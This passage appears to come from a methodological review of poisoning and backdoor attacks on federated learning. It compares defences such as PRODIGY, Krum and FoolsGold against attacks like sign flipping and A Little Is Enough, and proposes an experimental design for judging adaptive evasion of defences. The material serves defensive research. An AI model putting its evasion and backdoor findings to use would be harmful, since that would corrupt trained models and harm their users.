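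Sign flipping does not have this flaw, because each hostile client reverses its own, different update. It was the hardest attack for PRODIGY. With 2 of 20 clients hostile and non-IID data, PRODIGY reached 60.0% accuracy, while the five competing rules reached between 70.7% and 71.7%. Under A Little Is Enough, PRODIGY reached 69.9% and the others at most 53.5%. Its advantage in these tests therefore seems to depend on attackers sending copies of the same update. Ergisi and colleagues reasonably leave the best strategy for colluding attackers to future research, but their strongest adversary therefore remains untested.

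### Three questions that papers often merge

One successful attack shows that an attacker can beat a defence, but not how much harm would follow or how likely such an attacker is. Estimating the harm requires measurements of what happens to the model and its users. Estimating the likelihood requires information about attackers' costs, access and motives, which training simulations cannot supply.

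A failed attack doesn't establish safety, because a different attack might still succeed. *Decoding FL Defenses*, for example, trained a language model on posts from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, drawing 50 users per round and combining their updates by plain averaging. Fang and colleagues' attack did significant damage when 20% of users were hostile and none at low shares, whose upper limit the paper gives as 5% in one place and 2% in another. But Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client can control a plain average, and if 2% of users were hostile, about 64% of rounds would include at least one of them. The server also used an optimiser that rescales each step, which might blunt an extreme update. The experiment shows only that one attack failed under those conditions, so the paper overstates its result when it describes averaging as robust on a large scale.

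Testing a defense against more attacks helps, but even if ten attacks fail, the next one is not necessarily unlikely to succeed, because researchers do not pick attacks at random from all possible ones. A real attacker will look for one they missed.

A successful attack doesn't show that harm is likely. The attack on FLDetector kept hostile clients in the federation, but their offsets were no larger than ordinary prediction errors. The share of clients that escape detection doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose. The damaging result on the Stack Overflow dataset required control of about 68,000 users.

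The third question can change priorities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack that controls 20% of clients lowers accuracy by 40 points but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, while one that controls 0.1% of clients lowers accuracy by 1 point and has a 1 in 10 chance. The expected yearly losses are 0.004 and 0.1 points, so the weaker attack matters 25 times as much by this measure. Average accuracy loss would be a poor guide to the threat from a backdoor in a medical model, though, because a few errors chosen by the attacker could do most of the harm.

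### A design that would make results comparable

Researchers could make most of these results comparable by testing each attack in a static form and in an adaptive form that is otherwise identical. They would run both forms against the defence and against plain averaging, and include runs with no attacker. The comparison with plain averaging would show whether adaptation evaded the defence or merely strengthened the attack.

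Evasion's contribution can be estimated as the rise in backdoor accuracy under the defence minus the rise under plain averaging. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests, evasion accounted for about 60 points when the attackers replaced the last layer under FoolsGold, but only about 1 point when they adapted the Euclidean distance under trimmed mean. The estimate becomes unreliable when any of the accuracy figures is close to 0% or 100%, which is a reason to publish all of them and not just the difference.

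The attacker's declared budget should include the computing time and trial runs the researchers used for tuning, because a tuned attack and an untuned one can differ as much as the two versions of A Little Is Enough did. Papers should make the same disclosure for the defence. PRODIGY, for example, works best when the server has an accurate estimate of the number of hostile clients, so a test that supplies the true number favours it.

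Experiments should vary the share of malicious clients over a wide range, for example 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%, with a higher value for small federations of organisations. Readers could then see where damage begins and look up the share that fits their own system. At 0.01%, even one malicious client requires a federation of at least 10,000, but a smaller simulation can approximate this by controlling how often a malicious client appears.

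Repeated runs are essential because a defence can collapse in some runs and hold in others, and an average can hide this. In one of Ergisi and colleagues' tests with 100 clients, Krum with mixing reached 30.6% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.8 points. Two runs at about 3% and one at about 85% would give these figures. In that case, a paper with a single run could have reported either a total failure or a successful defence.

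This design requires 66 runs for each dataset and defence. Two server rules, five shares, three random seeds and two forms of the attack make 60, and six more runs have no attacker. Optimised attacks are also slow. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, Fang and colleagues' attack took 97 times as long as normal training. Testing fewer defences this way would still be more informative than producing another large table of attacks that nobody had fitted to the defences.
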